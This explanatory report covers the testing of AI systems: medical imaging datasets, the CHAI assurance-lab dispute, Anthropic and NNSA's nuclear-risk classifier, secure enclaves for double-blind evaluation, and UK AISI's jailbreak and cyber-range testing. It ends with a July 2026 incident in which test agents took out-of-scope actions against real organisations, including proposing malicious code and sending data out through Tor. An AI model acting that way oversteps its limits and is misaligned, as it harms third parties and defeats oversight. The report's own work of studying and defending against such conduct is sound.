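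Even in Leeds, only about a third of the model's alarms were correct, partly because other kinds of pneumonia look similar on an X-ray. When Harkness and colleagues used a subset of Leeds patients and removed those with other pneumonias, the AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.88. A developer who tests a model only on COVID patients and healthy people will therefore overestimate how well it would do on a real ward. The models also missed a larger share of cases in women than in men.

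### Consent, re-identification and commercial use

The NHS took scans and medical details from hospital records without asking the patients. According to NHS England's *National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database (NCCID) privacy notice*, the NHS relied on regulations that set aside the usual duty of confidence. Patients can object in some circumstances, but only if they know the database exists. In 2020 there were practical reasons not to ask for consent. Asking everyone would have been slow, and a database of volunteers would have poorly represented the sickest patients, who could not have answered. These reasons are weaker for new uses of the data now that the emergency is over.

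Removing names does not make patients anonymous. Someone who knows a patient's age, ethnicity, hospital and approximate admission date may be able to pick out their record, especially if the patient belongs to a small group. Testers need many of the same details to check whether a model works for that group, so deleting them would protect privacy but undermine fairness. As a compromise, Cushnan and colleagues left any count of fewer than seven people out of their paper.

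Linking databases adds to the risk because each may hold details that the other lacks. The NHS database keeps an encrypted form of each patient's NHS number so that researchers can link its data to other national records. In the US, *Demonstration of Interoperability Between MIDRC and N3C* used coded patient identifiers to combine MIDRC's X-rays with records from a second national COVID database.

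Identifying details can also remain in the image files. The National Cancer Institute's *Validate and Test Your DICOM De-Identification Algorithms Using MIDI Benchmark* lets developers of de-identification software check for this. They run their software on scans that contain invented personal details, and the benchmark checks whether the software has removed them.

Most of the privacy risk comes from the open parts of the collections, since developers never receive the hidden scans. Anyone can obtain MIDRC's open scans, whereas NHS England requires a committee to approve access, limits it to a year and allows only COVID research.

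Approved users of the NHS data include technology companies. NHSX also paid for their tests and promised not to claim their intellectual property. The public supplied both the data and the money in the hope of better tools for hospitals, but without published scores, patients cannot judge whether the tools are better.

### The dispute over private assurance laboratories

At the end of 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals, technology companies and start-ups, proposed that private US laboratories should test medical AI before hospitals bought it. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, wanted about 30 "assurance labs" spread across the country's regions and populations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Such a network could have tested a product on data from patients at many hospitals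 its developer had never worked with. Officials in the Biden administration supported the idea, partly because the FDA lacked staff, and two of them sat on CHAI's board as non-voting members until July 2024.

Critics objected that large incumbents would be judging their rivals. CHAI's backers included Microsoft, Amazon and major hospital systems such as Mayo Clinic and Duke, some of which might compete with the start-ups whose products the labs would test. Healthcare IT News' *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* reported that four Republican members of Congress had warned that the labs would lead to "regulatory capture", in which an industry controls the body that oversees it. At a meeting in October 2024, CHAI's members were still asking how the labs would disclose conflicts of interest and who would pay for the tests.

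The Trump administration publicly rejected the plan in October 2025. In *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* (Washington Examiner), Jim O'Neill, deputy secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and Marty Makary, head of the FDA, compared the plan to putting Boeing in charge of airline safety. They said they would not make taxpayers fund assurance labs or let CHAI act as a regulator with implicit government backing. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. accused CHAI of trying to build a "regulatory cartel" (Moura 2025, *Federal pushback on CHAI exposes rifts*).

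CHAI replied that its 3,000 members included start-ups and smaller healthcare providers, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won’t Squeeze Out The Startups*. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI was neither a gatekeeper nor a quasi-regulator, and that it had met officials at their request.

The officials overstated CHAI's power. Their article claimed that the Biden administration had let CHAI regulate start-ups, yet O'Neill himself stressed that it had no regulatory authority, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* reported. But there was still a conflict of interest, because a start-up that failed a lab's test would have lost customers if hospitals had come to expect the lab's approval. NIST avoids this problem when it tests face recognition because it has no product of its own to sell.

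The plan had collapsed months before the officials attacked it. Anderson dates the collapse to early 2025 and now calls the labs a misstep. He says hospitals cared more about monitoring AI they already used than about testing AI before buying it. One of the country's best-funded hospitals was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. The closest thing to a lab was an arrangement announced in May 2025, in which two medical schools supplied patient data to the company BeeKeeper AI for testing heart failure algorithms.

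By February 2026 CHAI had replaced the labs with a partner programme, made up largely of companies that help hospitals manage their AI. CHAI told these companies to stop calling themselves CHAI-certified. Microsoft and Amazon had left the coalition. The American Heart Association was working with the company Dandelion Health on a smaller lab for heart-related AI.

HHS has since concentrated on adoption. It requested public comments on how it could use regulation, payment and research funding to speed up the use of AI in healthcare. It may still put public money into testing, because one of its funding notices invites applications to run a "Validation Center" for AI tools that use medical images to support clinical decisions.

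## Nuclear weapons: using classified knowledge to test Claude

NIST and the medical collections hide their test data so that developers cannot train on it, whereas the law requires the US government to keep much of what it knows about nuclear weapons secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about how to design, make or use these weapons is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government declassifies it. Officials may share it only with people who have a security clearance and need it for their work.

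Classification makes it hard for a developer to find out on its own whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Suppose Claude, Anthropic's AI model, gives a detailed answer to a technical question about one. Staff without a clearance may not know whether the answer is correct, or whether it contains textbook material or something governments keep secret. They can't ask an official to mark it, because marking a secret answer as correct would confirm the secret.

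Biological weapons are easier to test for than nuclear weapons because much of the science is public and companies can hire scientists to judge the answers. Anthropic published ratings from an expert panel for its 2026 model Claude Mythos 5.1, and the biologists' median score for the model's help was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Most people with comparable knowledge of nuclear weapons gained it under a security clearance and are not allowed to write an answer key for a company.

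### A year of testing in a secure environment

In April 2024 Anthropic formed a partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear stockpile. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff spent about a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, trying to get dangerous answers out of it. Because Anthropic gave these specialists access to the model, they could judge its replies against classified information without telling Anthropic what that information was.

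Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* made the testing public in November 2024. A month earlier, President Biden had called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. The government extended this approach to cyber abilities in 2026.

Anthropic's account does not include the results of the red-teaming, so readers can't tell whether the safeguard that followed addressed an ability Claude already had or one that later models might gain.

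### How the knowledge left the classified setting

After the testing, NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier, a small AI model that labels conversations about nuclear subjects as concerning or harmless, much as a spam filter sorts email. Sorting conversations takes less secret knowledge than the red-teaming did. A tester has to know the correct answer to judge whether an answer about a weapon is correct, but it may be enough to know how the questions of someone who wants a weapon differ from those of someone studying reactors to recognise a suspicious conversation.

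NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it, and they used it to build the classifier.

Checking the classifier was harder because NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used examples from NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier, and the two sides repeated the process. The classifier was already monitoring some of Claude's traffic when Anthropic announced it in August 2025.

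The indicators probably didn't capture everything NNSA knew. A list that marked exactly where dangerous knowledge begins would reveal some of it, so an agency has a reason to keep its indicators broad and leave out the most sensitive ones. Broad indicators will flag some students and journalists, and leaving indicators out will let some dangerous conversations through. NNSA could partly correct for this when it checked the labels, because its staff could apply what they knew without explaining it.

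### Results on the synthetic prompts

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number of prompts at more than 300.

Anthropic did not report how many of the prompts were harmless, but its percentages imply that about 27% were. All the errors were missed detections, which made up 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) must have been concerning. In a test of 300 prompts, that would be only about 80 harmless prompts and about 220 concerning ones, of which the classifier missed 11.

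A sample of 220 is large enough for a fair estimate of the detection rate. Allowing for chance, the true rate on prompts like these is probably between 91% and 97%. The evidence on false positives is much weaker.

### The arithmetic of rare events

If a classifier wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless prompts, its chance of flagging none of *n* such prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out a value of *p* if this chance is below 5%, which happens when *p* is greater than about 3/*n*. For the 80 harmless prompts in this test, 3/*n* is 3.75%. So a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless nuclear conversation in 27 would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

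An error rate of that size would matter a great deal in practice because dangerous conversations are rare. If a billion conversations included a million on nuclear subjects, and 1,000 of those were dangerous, the classifier would catch 948 of the dangerous ones at the detection rate Anthropic reported. The table shows how many harmless nuclear conversations it would also flag.

| True false positive rate | Harmless nuclear conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
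|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | About 37,500 | 2.5% |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 9% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 49% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 90% |

A perfect score on 80 prompts is compatible with every row of the table. In the top row, reviewers would look through about 40 innocent conversations for each dangerous one, while in the bottom row nearly every flagged conversation would be dangerous. Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 harmless prompts without an error to rule out a false-positive rate above 0.1%, and about 30,000 to rule out one above 0.01%.

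The other 999 million conversations are about things like cooking and computer code. A classifier should rarely mistake these for weapons work, but even one mistake per 100,000 conversations would add about 10,000 false flags, and a test on nuclear subjects can't measure that error rate.

The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real conversations and that nobody has tuned the classifier to them. Anthropic says that its synthetic prompts were clearly harmful or clearly harmless, and that real traffic was more complex. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the company used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. Anthropic does not say whether the final scores came from prompts it had kept out of training. If they didn't, the true error rates could be higher than the 3/*n* rule suggests.

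### Performance on real conversations

In real use, the classifier produced false positives. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic discovered the mistake through a second tool, which has more context because it summarises several flagged conversations together. The summaries correctly identified these conversations as harmless.

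A second check can greatly improve the figures in the table. If it dismissed 99% of the 37,500 false flags in the top row and kept all 948 correct ones, about 375 false flags would remain, and 72% of the remaining flags would be correct. This works only if the second tool doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, and Anthropic gives no error rate for the second tool.

Anthropic also has some evidence that the classifier catches dangerous requests outside the synthetic test. During routine testing, some of Anthropic's red-teamers sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts, and the classifier flagged them. The red-teamers didn't know about the classifier, so this was a fairer trial than the synthetic test. But Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts they sent or whether the classifier missed any.

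Counting the dangerous conversations that the classifier misses among real users is even harder, because neither NNSA nor Anthropic can do it alone. NNSA's specialists could recognise such a conversation, but the partnership used synthetic prompts so that the specialists would not see users' chats. Anthropic can look at the chats but lacks the classified knowledge to recognise every dangerous one.

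### Objections to the partnership

Anthropic screens its customers' conversations by criteria that it cannot fully check. If NNSA chose a wrong criterion, for instance by treating a widely taught subject as suspicious, the company would have little basis for disputing it. Anthropic can catch some errors by reading what the classifier flags and noticing when too many of the conversations are innocent, as it did with the news from the Middle East, but it has no similar way to notice that an indicator is missing.

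Secrecy can also conceal disagreement among experts. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 for chemical weapons risks, two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it zero. Readers can see from those ratings how uncertain the judgement is, but the public would not know if NNSA's specialists disagreed as widely about Claude.

A second objection is that the threat may be overstated. A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, which is expensive to produce and which governments guard closely. A chatbot can't supply it. A model trained on public text also has no obvious source of classified facts.

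There are still reasons to take the threat seriously. A government that already has the material might save time with expert help, and a model might combine scattered public facts into something that NNSA would classify. NNSA's Wendin Smith told Axios in 2024 that there was "a national security imperative" in testing for nuclear and radiological risks. A single success would do so much harm that a cheap safeguard may be worth having even if the chance is tiny. But that chance depends partly on what Claude can do, and the public has no red-teaming results to judge that by. A summary rating like the one for biology would help, though a hostile government might also use it to decide whether the model was worth trying.

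Commercial ties raise a further concern. In July 2025, a month before the classifier was announced, Anthropic extended Claude to about 10,000 staff at Lawrence Livermore, which designs nuclear weapons, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*. NNSA oversees the laboratory, so the agency was testing a product that its own laboratory had adopted. In August, Anthropic listed the nuclear work among its steps to speed up government use of AI, alongside a $200 million partnership with the Defense Department and an offer to provide Claude to all three branches of government for $1.

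A company that wants government contracts has a reason to please the agency that tests its model, and an agency that relies on the model has a reason to find it safe. There is no public evidence that either incentive affected the results. Anthropic also went beyond obtaining a favourable assessment by running the classifier, which costs it money and sometimes flags customers by mistake.

### The partnership in 2026

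The partnership was exposed to politics despite Anthropic's government business. In February 2026, during a dispute over military use of Claude, President Trump ordered most federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Agencies had six months to phase the technology out. By September, the Defense Department was preparing to move the last of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

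Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have announced what the review meant for the nuclear partnership. Anthropic runs the classifier on its own service and can keep doing so without the government. But if NNSA has withdrawn, Anthropic will receive no new indicators and will have nobody with classified knowledge to check the labels as models and users' questions change. The company's summary of catastrophic risks from Mythos 5.1 covers chemical weapons, biological weapons and autonomous AI, but includes no finding on nuclear weapons. This is only weak evidence that nuclear testing has stopped, because Anthropic's 2025 account also left out the red-teaming results.

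### Other developers and the national laboratories

Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The Forum now runs a group on nuclear risks that draws on its members' expertise. No other developer appears to have announced a classifier built with NNSA, but some may have adopted the method quietly. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* explains that the group publishes material only after experts have reviewed it, because of possible "information and attention hazards".

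Adoption may be harder than the spokesperson suggested. Another company could reuse the indicators, but it would still need to measure false positives on its own traffic, because its users may ask different questions. The method also suits only developers that run their models on their own servers, because a developer that releases its weights can't monitor conversations with the copies other people download and run.

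NNSA has continued to work with other technology companies. In June 2026, it announced a cloud computing environment, set up with Amazon Web Services, for information classified as Secret/Restricted Data. "Restricted Data" is the legal term for nuclear information that the Atomic Energy Act protects. NNSA presented the project as part of its digital modernisation, not as a way to test AI. Testers could in principle run a commercial model alongside classified nuclear data in such an environment, if the developer was willing to put the model's weights there.

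## Secure enclaves: testing when neither side will show its secrets

NIST's hidden tests are hard to extend to closed frontier models, because either the developer must hand over its weights or the testers must reveal their questions. A secure enclave is meant to avoid this choice. It is protected hardware that hides the code and data it runs from the machine's owner, so the model can answer the testers' questions on a computer that neither side can look into.

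### What each side fears

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, assign each side two sets, the things it wants to keep private and the things it needs from the other side. A mutual privacy problem exists when each side's private set overlaps with what the other needs.

Developers want to hide their weights, architecture and training methods because competitors could copy them. They also want to hide any version of the model without safeguards. Testers want to hide their questions to keep them out of the developer's training data, and because questions about cyberattacks or weapons may themselves be dangerous. They may also want to hide how they score the answers. Volkswagen cheated on US emissions tests using only the published procedure, which was detailed enough for its cars to detect a test from signs such as the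 position of the steering wheel.

A developer needs to know that testers are staying within agreed limits. The easiest way to check is to watch what they type, but this also shows the developer the test questions, which it doesn't need to see.

Testers usually compromise by using the developer's servers in return for the developer's promise to keep no logs. Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that such promises and strict contracts have long kept outside prompts confidential. However, testers cannot check whether the developer keeps its promise, and a contract doesn't prevent accidents. The makers of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set.

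### How a test runs inside an enclave

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes the protocol in detail. Both sides first agree on the code. Each can supply a mock version of its secret, such as a fake model that accepts the same inputs, so the other can write and debug code without the real one. Both then review the final code. The developer must check that the "result" won't contain the weights, and the tester must check that the code won't save the questions or send them out.

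One side then rents a machine with suitable chips. The manufacturer has built a secret number into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key, and publishes certificates that identify genuine keys. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each layer of its software, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of that layer changes. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, and each side compares them with those of the software it approved. Each side also supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. This process, called remote attestation, proves which code is running, but not that the code is free of mistakes.

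The signed report includes a public key that the enclave has just created. Each side uses this key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, and sends its secret over it. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the machine's owner can't read it. The agreed code puts the questions to the model and sends the result to the agreed recipients. The enclave then shuts down and destroys its keys.

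Developers may also want to hide the code that runs their model. This code mostly does elementary arithmetic on arrays of numbers, using operations from public software libraries. The protocol lets a developer redact parts of its code if a program confirms that those parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network. The tester can then approve the code without learning how the model works.

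### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on private data, tried the method in 2024 with staff from the UK institute and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that both sides used stand-ins for their secrets. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, replaced Anthropic's private models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology problems, replaced the institute's confidential data. The enclave used an Nvidia H100, a chip for running AI models, in Microsoft's cloud.

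With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the model and data into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the other 96% agreeing on what to run.

The pilot showed that two organisations could get through the process together, but five questions to an obsolete model could reveal nothing about AI safety. It also left three technical problems unsolved:

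- A large model needs many chips, and the pilot did not test whether the method works at that scale.
- The timing of messages between those chips might reveal something about the model.
- The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real test.

OpenMined concedes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot missed the central milestone, protecting two organisations' real secrets.

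### The 2026 tests of Gemini

OpenMined and its partners reached that milestone in the summer of 2026 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that audits AI companies, tested the model on unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts were designed to elicit help with weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime, among other things. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret prompts, on content that would be harmful in Singapore.

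The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in its family, which fitted on a single H100 and had been on general release for a year, so this was not pre-release testing of a leading model. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI took no payment, graded the answers itself and gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a score, so the public knows that the method worked but not how well the model performed.

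The test also fell short of the protocol. In their 2026 report, Trask and colleagues explain that rewriting Gemini's code to use only public operations would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore accepted some code that it could not inspect and no program had checked against the approved list. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that its hash matched the published source code. The machine was in Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

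AVERI therefore relied on Google for part of its protection against Google. This was still better than a promise to keep no logs, because prompts are much less likely to end up in training data by accident. But a government with classified questions also has to consider deliberate spying, which this version of the method is weaker against.

### What each side must still trust

Even if everyone follows the protocol, both sides must trust the chip maker to keep its keys secret and not to collude with the cloud provider. They also depend on their own review of the code, because the enclave does not stop harmful programs from running.

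Both sides must also trust anyone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that the attacker puts a small, cheap device between a memory chip and its slot, and must also take control of the operating system's core. The attack takes three minutes and works against the Intel and AMD protections that the two pilots relied on. SecurityWeek reported that keys stolen this way can also defeat Nvidia's protections. An attacker could then run a test on an unprotected machine without attestation revealing the problem. Neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix, according to SC Media.

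The attack requires physical access, so the risk depends on who hosts the enclave. A developer that hosts it could use the attack to see the test data, and a tester that hosts it could steal the weights. Using a third company's data centre, as in the 2024 pilot, is safer for both, but a developer such as Google would then have to put its weights on another company's hardware.

Attesting the code also doesn't prove that the developer loaded the right model, because the weights are a secret input. A developer could submit a more cautious version than the one it sells. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose that the enclave publish a hash of the weights along with the result. Customers could later check that the model answering them has the same hash, but only if the developer also runs its product in enclaves. Anthropic has been researching such a system, partly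 to protect its weights from theft.

### The cost in speed and money

Trask and colleagues, citing Nvidia, put the loss of computing speed below 5%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured a larger loss on the type of Google Cloud machine used for Gemini. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of 1% to 3% on newer chips with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed, not security.

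| Source | Hardware | Model | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Ordinary processors, no AI chip | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), against $2.61 without an enclave and $0.12 on an unprotected AI chip |
| Wang and colleagues | One Nvidia H100 | Two models, 7 and 30 billion parameters | Unprotected machine produced 18% and 21% more text per second |
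| Asad and Grunseid | Four Nvidia B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | About 1.5% less text per second, after tuning |

Even the worst of these losses on AI chips is acceptable for a test that runs for a few hours or days. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacles now.

Model size may still be a problem. Some frontier models have more than a trillion parameters and need clusters of machines, but Asad and Grunseid tested only up to eight chips in one machine and did not measure transfers between machines. Developers also use different kinds of chip, and Google's own AI chips did not support this protection as of late 2025, according to elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*.

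### Why testers want more than a score

A score can mislead even when an enclave computes it correctly. Schnabl and colleagues gave a compressed version of Llama 3.1 a set of multiple-choice questions. It scored 51.4% when they counted unreadable answers as wrong, and 57.4% when they left those answers out. The scoring program therefore could not read about one answer in ten. Some of those answers may have been correct, but someone would have to read them to find out.

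Grading errors matter more in tests of dangerous abilities, where a misread answer or a refusal can look like a lack of skill. MLCommons warns that its results vary considerably, partly because software grades subjective questions. Transcripts matter even more when a model works as an agent over many steps. UK AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

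Schnabl and colleagues' protocol releases only one aggregate result. The Gemini test was less strict, since AVERI received the model's answers. Google had little reason to object, because any customer can see such answers. A developer would have more reason to object to releasing reasoning traces or the model's internal activity.

Google could not see the prompts or the answers, which makes it hard to dispute a grade or to reproduce a failure and fix it. Secrecy can also make a test worse. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who realised, after reading an early audit of one of their models, that they could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour had they known more about the auditors' methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give testers more information about the model, which would preserve the testers' independence. Testers could also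 reveal some of their prompts after a test and retire them. MLCommons keeps prompts in reserve to replace those it has used.

### Other ways to keep both secrets

Homomorphic encryption lets the developer run a model on the tester's encrypted questions without being able to read them, and only the tester can decrypt the answers. Nobody has to trust a chip maker. But each encrypted operation takes far more work than an ordinary one, and a large model performs billions of operations for every word, so the method is much too slow for frontier models. It also doesn't show which model the developer ran. A zero-knowledge proof could show this without revealing the weights, but Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as slower by orders of magnitude.

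**Splitting the computation.** In secure multi-party computation, each party holds a random-looking share of every secret number. For example, 7 might be split into 52 and −45. The parties can add numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. A language model does billions of multiplications per word, so the parties would spend most of the time exchanging messages. The secrets are also safe only as long as the parties don't pool their shares.

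**Adding noise to results.** Differential privacy protects individual questions or patient records from someone who sees only the published result. One question among *n* can change a percentage score by at most 100/*n* points, so the tester adds random noise scaled to that maximum divided by a privacy setting, *ε*. A smaller *ε* gives more privacy but adds more noise. With 100 questions, the noise is typically about 1.4 points at *ε* = 1, but about 14 points at *ε* = 0.1, which is enough to make most comparisons useless. The method doesn't hide the questions or weights while the test runs, so it can only supplement the other methods.

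Testers can work in a supervised room on the developer's premises, where they can read sensitive material without taking it away. According to MINT Research, METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI in 2026 studying a hacking incident that involved the company's AI agents, and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. A score from an enclave would not have been enough for this investigation. But visits take a lot of staff time, the developer sets the terms, and testers who bring secret questions must type them into the developer's computers.

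### Agreements since the pilot

The US centre has also taken an interest in enclaves. In March 2026 it signed a cooperative research agreement with OpenMined to study how to test AI systems when the models, data or benchmarks must stay confidential, including for national security reasons (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). The results are to inform voluntary standards. The announcement names no developer or model. Philanthropy has paid for much of OpenMined's work in this area. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists a two-year grant of $10.9 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

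Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed an enclave that would give auditors access to more than the model's answers. According to Tinfoil (2026), the company whose enclaves Pour Demain uses, auditors could record some of the model's internal activity and alter it to see how the model's behaviour changes. The enclave would restrict and monitor whatever they tried to export.

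## The UK AI Security Institute: testing models before release

The UK institute took part in the 2024 enclave pilot, but its regular tests depend on trust instead of special hardware. Developers give it access to unreleased models, often with some safeguards switched off, though no law requires them to.

The institute (AISI) is a publicly funded research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and was opening an office in San Francisco, according to its own timeline. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with attracting skilled people despite paying less than private companies.

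They also point out its main weakness, which is that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model. Changing this would take legislation, and the institute isn't asking for such a power. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers. It wants to help them work out good practice, which could later inform formal technical standards.

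### What developers have given the institute

The institute had begun testing models before release by February 2024. In April it agreed with its US counterpart to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models. They tested two models together that year, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The results matter little now because both models are obsolete, but the tests set a precedent for two governments examining the same model at the same stage. The White House departed from that precedent in 2026.

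UK AISI reports that it had studied more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025. Some developers now give it very deep access. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) read the full written reasoning of every model they analysed, from both Anthropic and OpenAI. They also ran the models without their cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking.

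Developers also let the institute attack their safeguards. It has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, and developers have used its findings to fix weaknesses. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the department's annual report, say it has identified "dozens" of vulnerabilities, though this count doesn't show how serious they were.

A universal jailbreak is a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's summary of the institute's work, reports that the time the institute's specialists needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold increase. The extra time deters casual attackers but offers less protection against a determined specialist, who needs to find the method only once and can then post it online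 for others.

### Cyber tests in 2026

The institute measures hacking ability partly with separate tasks of varying difficulty. It uses the results to estimate a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The horizon would grow nearly threefold in a year at the earlier rate and nearly sixfold at the later one.

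Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. They solved so much of the test suite that it could no longer measure their horizons precisely. The institute could not tell whether progress had sped up permanently or made a one-time jump.

Its harder tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI agent must break into on its own over many steps. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

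An early version of Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version, which Anthropic also gave to its partners, completed it in 6 of 10 and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower.

| Range | Version of Mythos Preview | Completed attempts | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate network | Earlier | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Corporate network | Later | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
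| Industrial control system | Later | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The intervals are wide because ten attempts is a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in ten only about 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. Three successes in ten are reasonably compatible with any rate in between.

The two intervals for the corporate network overlap a great deal, so the results are weak evidence that the later version was better at this attack. If the versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance alone would split the successes at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower adds some evidence that it had improved, but the earlier version could have failed all ten of its attempts there even with a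 success rate of about 25%.

With 100 attempts, a success rate of 30% would have an interval of about 21% to 40%. But each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that sharply rising computing costs and the pace of new releases are putting pressure on evaluators.

For some decisions, ten attempts are enough. A single success proves that the model can carry out the whole attack, and an attacker can try more than once. Ten independent attempts would give an attacker about a 50% chance of at least one success if the success rate were 7%, and a 97% chance if it were 30%. Real attackers would do worse if a failed attempt alerted the network's defenders. The institute is building harder ranges with active defences to measure how much difference that makes.

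### The July 2026 incident

On the morning of 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The staff running the test reviewed the agent's activity and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real software project.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the test compared a new cyber range with an existing one. Staff ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. They gave the agents internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, aimed at real people and organisations.

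| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

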